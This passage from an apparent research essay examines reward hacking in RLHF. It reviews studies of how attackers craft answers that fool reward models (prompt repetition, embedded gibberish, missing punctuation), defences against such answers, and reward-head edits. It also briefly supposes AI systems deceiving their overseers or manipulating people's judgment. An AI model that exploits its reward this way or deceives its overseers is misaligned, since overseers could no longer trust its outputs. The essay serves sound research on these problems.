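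The users of one website aren't a representative sample, and they answered a different question, "Which do you rank higher?", while looking at pictures. Even a perfect reward model might therefore have a τ well below 1. These differences are a weaker explanation for the asterisks and for the low rank of "Black people".

### Values that come from the base model

One model's preference for love and another's for freedom could have come from different votes or from the language models their developers started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 54 questions, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words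 lower, than reward models built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

The probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words showed the same difference before any preference training. To rule out differences in the votes as the cause, the researchers trained reward models on both, with the same comparisons and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

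Training on more comparisons reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. With another data set, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove that difference. But a reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed greatly from each other. That team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its preferences too.

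This is fairly direct evidence that what a network has already learned shapes the values it learns from people's votes. That fits with the Bradley–Terry loss, which constrains only the scores of outputs that appear in the votes, so the scores of other outputs depend on how the model generalizes. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how a model groups things, because Llama and Gemma also differ in size, design and vocabulary. Christian and colleagues traced the bias to word probabilities and didn't test whether either model groups things as people do. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is the more human answer, so the result can't show whether a more human-like base model would leave a smaller exploitable gap.

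The inherited bias affects the answers an optimizer would favour. The ten answers that Gemma-based reward models scored highest for the question about the greatest thing ever included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

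## Whether robust or human-like reward models are exploited less

According to the third link in the argument, an optimizer would exploit a reward model less if the model's representation were more human-like. Most of the relevant experiments make the reward model more robust but don't measure whether its representation becomes more human-like. Either change could reduce exploitation without the other, so the evidence for each should be assessed separately.

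### Training on answers that fool the score

Text has no equivalent of a change too small to see, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of an answer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead looked for any bad answer that got a high score. They trained a language model to write such answers and used a second reward model, in place of people, to decide which answers were bad. The attacking model earned

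r₁ − λ × r₂, provided that r₁ was above its usual level for the prompt

Here r₁ is the score under attack and r₂ is the second model's score, both in standard deviations. The weight λ matters because two models can both rate an answer as good but give it different scores. Suppose one answer gets 4 and 1 from the two models, and another gets 1 and −2. With λ = 1, each answer gives the attacker 3 points, although both models rate the first as good. With λ = 10, the answers give −6 and 21 points, so the attacker learns to write the kind of answer that only the target rates as good. When the researchers weighted the two scores equally, the share of successful attacks in a simulated test fell from 93 to 16 per cent.

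They attacked three of the best open reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded according to human judges and two AI judges.

| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
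| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The models had different weaknesses. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model favoured long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model favoured answers without punctuation. The human judges usually noticed, but Llama 405B caught only 24 per cent of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron. Part of that gap may be due to a stricter rule for AI judges, which had to prefer the same answer regardless of which was shown first.

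To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attacker's answer as the loser. They retrained the model from scratch, attacked it again and repeated the repair. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A language model trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary one.

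In the simulated test, where a larger reward model supplied the gold score, the repair mostly prevented quality from declining after its peak, and barely raised the peak itself. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from it, but developers lack the reliable measure of quality needed to know when to stop. The repair also raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of agreement with preferences, only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. So two reward models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons can differ a lot in how much optimization they withstand.

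Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and a reward model, rather than people, compared the language models trained on these scores. The method also relies on the second reward model to identify bad answers, so it can't find a bad answer that both models overrate. That could be a serious gap, since Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that reward models agree with one another much more than with people.

The second model's disagreement predicts the gold score only in extreme cases. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but −0.05 among ordinary answers. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. The whole procedure took three times the computing time of ordinary training.

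### Protection that doesn't transfer

A reward model that withstands one attack may fail against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, for both reward models and models that rank search results. Both kinds of model score texts, so the researchers could define failure for both as scoring a worse text above a better one.

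For reward models, the researchers chose 100 prompts on which every model had ranked the answers correctly. A search program then edited each rejected answer up to 512 times, until it outscored the good one. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted a success whenever the answer's score rose. The table shows success rates in per cent, so lower numbers are better for the reward model.

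| Reward model trained on | Simple edits, such as typing errors | Swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Shifted word representations | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

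Training on shifted word representations is the method closest to adversarial training in vision. It applies the same min-max objective to the numbers that stand for each word, but it gave little protection here. Training on several attacks together worked best overall. Even then, an attack that swapped in plausible words succeeded 97 per cent of the time, though it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. This robustness slows exploitation without ruling it out, which may be enough if training is short.

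Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B. The language model drifted less from its starting point, measured by KL per token, when the reward model had received the combined adversarial training. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the resulting models' answers to 1,774 prompts. The table gives the results, in per cent, for a reward model with a medium amount of adversarial training.

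| Comparison | KL penalty | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust score against ordinary score | 0.01 | 46.3 | 11.1 | 42.6 |
| Robust score against ordinary score | 0.02 | 46.1 | 14.0 | 39.9 |
| Ordinary score against no preference training | 0.01 | 55.5 | 5.3 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary score against no preference training | 0.02 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 40.3 |

The advantage of the robust score is statistically significant but small. The language model trained on it gave slightly better answers and drifted less, which suggests that some of the drift under the ordinary score came from exploiting that score. However, the robust score might also just reward changes less strongly, and stopping the ordinary run earlier could have had a similar effect. Comparing answers at equal drift would separate these explanations.

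Another result is harder to explain by average accuracy. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training predicted held-out preferences less well than the ordinary one, but the language model trained on it still won more comparisons than it lost. The evidence still depends on Gemini's judgment, and AI judges can differ greatly from people on unusual answers, as when Llama 405B failed to spot most of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron.

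### Editing the reward head

The score can also become less exploitable while the representation stays exactly the same. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, changed only the reward head, the list of weights w that turns a reward model's final activations h into a score:

r = w · h

They first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a similar one that has a specific flaw. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote them with flaws such as invented authority, missing steps or deleted caveats. Law students checked the results. The good and flawed answers in these pairs have almost the same average length, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the errors.

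Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of test pairs, but these averages included severe failures. One model preferred the answer with its caveats intact only 21 per cent of the time.

For each of a model's three or four weakest categories, the researchers took training pairs on which it had preferred the flawed answer. The average difference between the flawed and good answers' activations gave a direction associated with being fooled. They then removed these directions from the head:

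new w = w − α × (the part of w that lies along those directions)

Suppose w is (3, 4) and the direction associated with being fooled is (0, 1). A flawed answer is 1 point lower than the good one on the first feature and 2 points higher on the second, so the original head scores the flawed answer −3 + 8 = 5 points higher. With α = 1, the new head is (3, 0) and scores the good answer 3 points higher. With α = 1.25, the head is (3, −1) and scores the good answer 5 points higher.

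Liu and colleagues selected values of α from 1.10 to 2.50. Above 1, the edited score penalizes the direction instead of ignoring it, so an optimizer could raise the score by moving the opposite way. That could be harmless if the direction contains only the flaw, but the directions also overlapped with one for polished, elaborate writing. Removing that style direction alone didn't help on average.

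On the categories chosen for editing, the average share of correct preferences rose from about 62 to 86 per cent. Fine-tuning the models on examples of the same flaws raised it to only about 70 per cent. On the other categories, five of the eight models improved and three got slightly worse.

This helps show where errors arise, because the edit greatly changed each model's preferences between good and flawed answers without changing its representation or how closely that representation resembled people's. However, the flaws were prepared in advance, and nobody trained a language model against the edited scores. Such training could exploit other weaknesses among the thousands of directions that the edit didn't change.

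### Vision features as a reward

The closest experiment on representation comes from image generation. The reward model PickScore had led Stable Diffusion 3 to produce lower-quality pictures, so Mao and colleagues tried replacing it with features from DINOv2, which was not trained on preference votes. They kept DINOv2's weights fixed and added a small classifier that learned to distinguish the generator's pictures from reference pictures. The generator received a higher reward when the classifier mistook its pictures for reference pictures. The reward was based on both the whole picture and randomly chosen patches, so it responded to overall structure and local detail.

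The reference pictures came from Qwen-Image, another image generator. The classifier also kept training, with ten updates for each update to the generator, so it could correct flaws that the generator exploited. The result is hard to interpret because the new reward differed from PickScore in its features, its source of supervision and its ability to adapt.

Experts compared the resulting pictures in pairs. On aesthetics, they preferred the generator trained with DINOv2 to the original Stable Diffusion 3 in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. The table shows three image-quality comparisons that help separate the possible causes.

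| Winning reward | Losing reward | Win rate on quality |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, updated during training | PickScore, fixed | 70.0% |
| DINOv2 classifier, updated | DINOv2 similarity to reference pictures, fixed | 66.3% |
| DINOv2 classifier, updated | PickScore, fixed | 93.5% |

Updating helped with either set of features, so it accounts for some of the improvement. Mao and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between the two updated rewards, but we can estimate the result roughly with the Bradley–Terry formula. A win rate of 93.5 per cent corresponds to a difference of 2.67 points, and a win rate of 70 per cent corresponds to 0.85 points. Subtracting leaves 1.82 points, which would give the updated DINOv2 reward a win rate of about 86 per cent over the updated PickScore. If people's choices fit the formula at all well, updating doesn't explain all of the improvement.

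The remaining difference could still come from the reference pictures. Both DINOv2 rewards favored pictures that resembled Qwen-Image's output. The updated PickScore used the same kind of references, but it had started from human votes. The researchers retrained its last two layers only when the generator's average score overtook that of the references. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to produce anime. The DINOv2 features made styles easy to tell apart, but the reference pictures determined which style earned a reward.

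It is also unclear whether DINOv2 is the more human-like starting point. It agreed with people's odd-one-out choices more often than a SigLIP-family model did, but CLIP, which PickScore is based on, predicted beauty ratings especially well. Mao and colleagues also used SigLIP in place of DINOv2. They show improved pictures but do not report human win rates.

None of these studies put a robust or human-aligned vision encoder into an otherwise unchanged reward model and then measured reward hacking. Researchers could do this with existing models by fitting the same kind of head to the same votes, using either ordinary CLIP and its robust FARE version or DINOv2 before and after AligNet. They could then train identical generators against the resulting reward models, stop them at the same KL and ask people to judge the pictures.

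Human-like features might not perform best in that comparison. Training on similarity judgments could make an encoder worse at telling a sleeping puppy from a snarling dog. It could also teach the encoder to ignore the warped strings of a tennis racket, which a reward model for image generators needs to detect. Robust features might help mainly against exploits that use fine patterns.

### Whether a score has to withstand search

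How much this matters depends on how developers use the score. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes the main AI system from the helper systems, such as reward models, that developers use to train or check it. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people evaluate answers too difficult to check alone. It rates the risk lower for imitating human demonstrations, where there is no score to inflate, and for audits whose results don't feed back into training.

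One of its arguments is that great skill doesn't make a system robust. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but an opponent that learned to exploit KataGo specifically, and was trained with less than 14 per cent of its computing power, beat it in 97 per cent of games. A later version of the attack won 76 per cent of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. By analogy, an overseer that usually judges better than people could still have weaknesses that a much simpler system finds.

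In 2023, the essay gave a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy, 45 per cent that they would do so afterwards and 35 per cent that they never would. It used a fairly low standard for "solved", which meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

A common reply is that a reward model only has to be right about what the current generator produces, and developers can keep collecting human judgments of those outputs. On this view, poor robustness mainly makes training more expensive, because people have to supply more corrections. If larger models learn more from each correction, the problem may shrink as models grow.

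The earlier example of a rare output whose score is 10 points too high supports this reply. Optimization makes that output so common that someone who looked at ten outputs would almost certainly see it, and common errors are easy to correct as long as people recognize them.

But the corrections have to arrive in time and apply to more than the exploit that prompted them. If every new exploit needs its own human judgments, a learned score saves little work over asking people directly. Experiments on text give mixed evidence. Bukharin and colleagues needed only two rounds of about 1,000 examples to stop their attack, but Tamber and colleagues found that protection against one kind of attack often didn't extend to others.

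A temporary exploit could also have lasting effects. If a system is rewarded for deceiving its overseer, later corrections might remove the deception or might teach the system to deceive more carefully. One proposed safeguard is to train the system against the current reward model, collect human judgments of the result, then restore the system to its earlier state and train it on the corrected score. The system would keep nothing it learned from the faulty reward, but repeating the training would take more compute. People who expect exploits of a reward model to be obvious and harmless see less need for this safeguard.

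FAR.AI's essay prefers methods that can tolerate a faulty helper to methods that depend on a perfect one. A method in this spirit comes from Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It leaves the reward model alone and gives less weight to outputs whose verdict would change easily. An output's lead is its score minus the average score of its group. The method calculates

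stability = |lead| / distance from the group's average activations

weight = 1 − ε / stability

Suppose two answers both lead by 0.5 points, but one is 2 units from the group's average and the other is 8 units away. Their stabilities are 0.25 and 0.0625. With ε = 0.05, the answers get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the more unusual answer has less influence on training. It would need a lead of 2 points to get the same weight as the other.

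Ono and colleagues report better win rates than competing methods in most cases when a gold reward model judges summaries and responses to general instructions. Their method also depends directly on the network's representation. If the network represents a strange answer as close to ordinary ones, the measured distance will be small and the method will give the answer's score too much weight. A more human-like representation might help here, but the study didn't vary how human-like the representation was.

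### Designs that avoid searching for high grades

A more radical view is that developers shouldn't build a system whose goal is to find plans that another system, or a person, will grade highly. For example, a mother may want her child to work hard. A child who cares only about her judging the work to be hard may at first behave like a child who cares about working hard. But if the first child discovers a way to fool her, using it would fully achieve that child's goal, while the second child would have no such reason to use it.

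A better evaluator would make the mother harder to fool without changing what the first child is looking for. The designers would still have built one part of the system to search for mistakes in another. If the system considers every possible plan, the evaluator has to grade even the most deceptive ones correctly. On this view, making the score more robust addresses a problem that a different design would mostly avoid.

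This argument doesn't rule out rewards in training. Rewards change a system's habits, and it can learn to work hard without acquiring the goal of being rewarded. It may use its own rough judgments to choose between a few plans without searching for the plan it would rate highest. Misleading information from someone else could still fool such a system, but the system would have no reason of its own to produce any.

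However, the image generators had no goal of fooling their reward models. The training procedure found the overrated pictures through the kind of search that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes, which requires no such goal. Changing an AI system's goals may therefore reduce the danger after training, but a flawed score can still determine which habits the system acquires during training.

Strong optimization may also be hard to avoid on new tasks. If nobody can demonstrate the desired behaviour and trial and error is impractical, a system may have to compare plans by a learned estimate of their value. Restricting which plans it can consider would limit the damage from errors in that estimate, but might also exclude the unfamiliar solutions that made the system useful.

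### When human judgment is the weak point

The discussion so far has used human judgment as the standard, but people may have adversarial examples too. Human values developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and people may judge poorly or arbitrarily far outside it. An AI system that sincerely tried to satisfy people could offer them irresistible entertainment or a persuasive but mistaken moral argument, because a search for what people like most might find the cases where their liking is least reliable.

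Someone could also do this deliberately. It is relatively easy to measure whether a message has persuaded its target, so a system can practise persuasion and improve. Defending a person is harder because the defender has to distinguish manipulation from information that should change that person's mind, and blocking every outside message would keep out both.

A sceptic might ask what it means for values to be wrong about themselves. An image classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong about the animal, but if someone's values favour one strange future over another, there may be no further fact for them to get wrong. The person might also have no preference between two completely unfamiliar futures, so there would be no arbitrary preference to exploit.

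One answer is that people already regard some of their values as more arbitrary than others. They would probably trust a value they had examined for years more than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. People can also be wrong about a situation without their values being wrong. Someone who donates to an ineffective charity may care about helping others but misjudge how much the donation helps.

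The disagreement looks less puzzling if the standard is what the same person would conclude with more time and information. A voter who chooses a picture at a glance and then notices an extra finger has found an error by their own standards. This standard doesn't settle every case, because reflection can also lead people into elaborate mistakes, and two people who reflect carefully may still disagree. But "human judgment" can refer to several targets, and a reward model fitted to votes that people cast in a few seconds will learn their quick preferences, however human-like its representation is.
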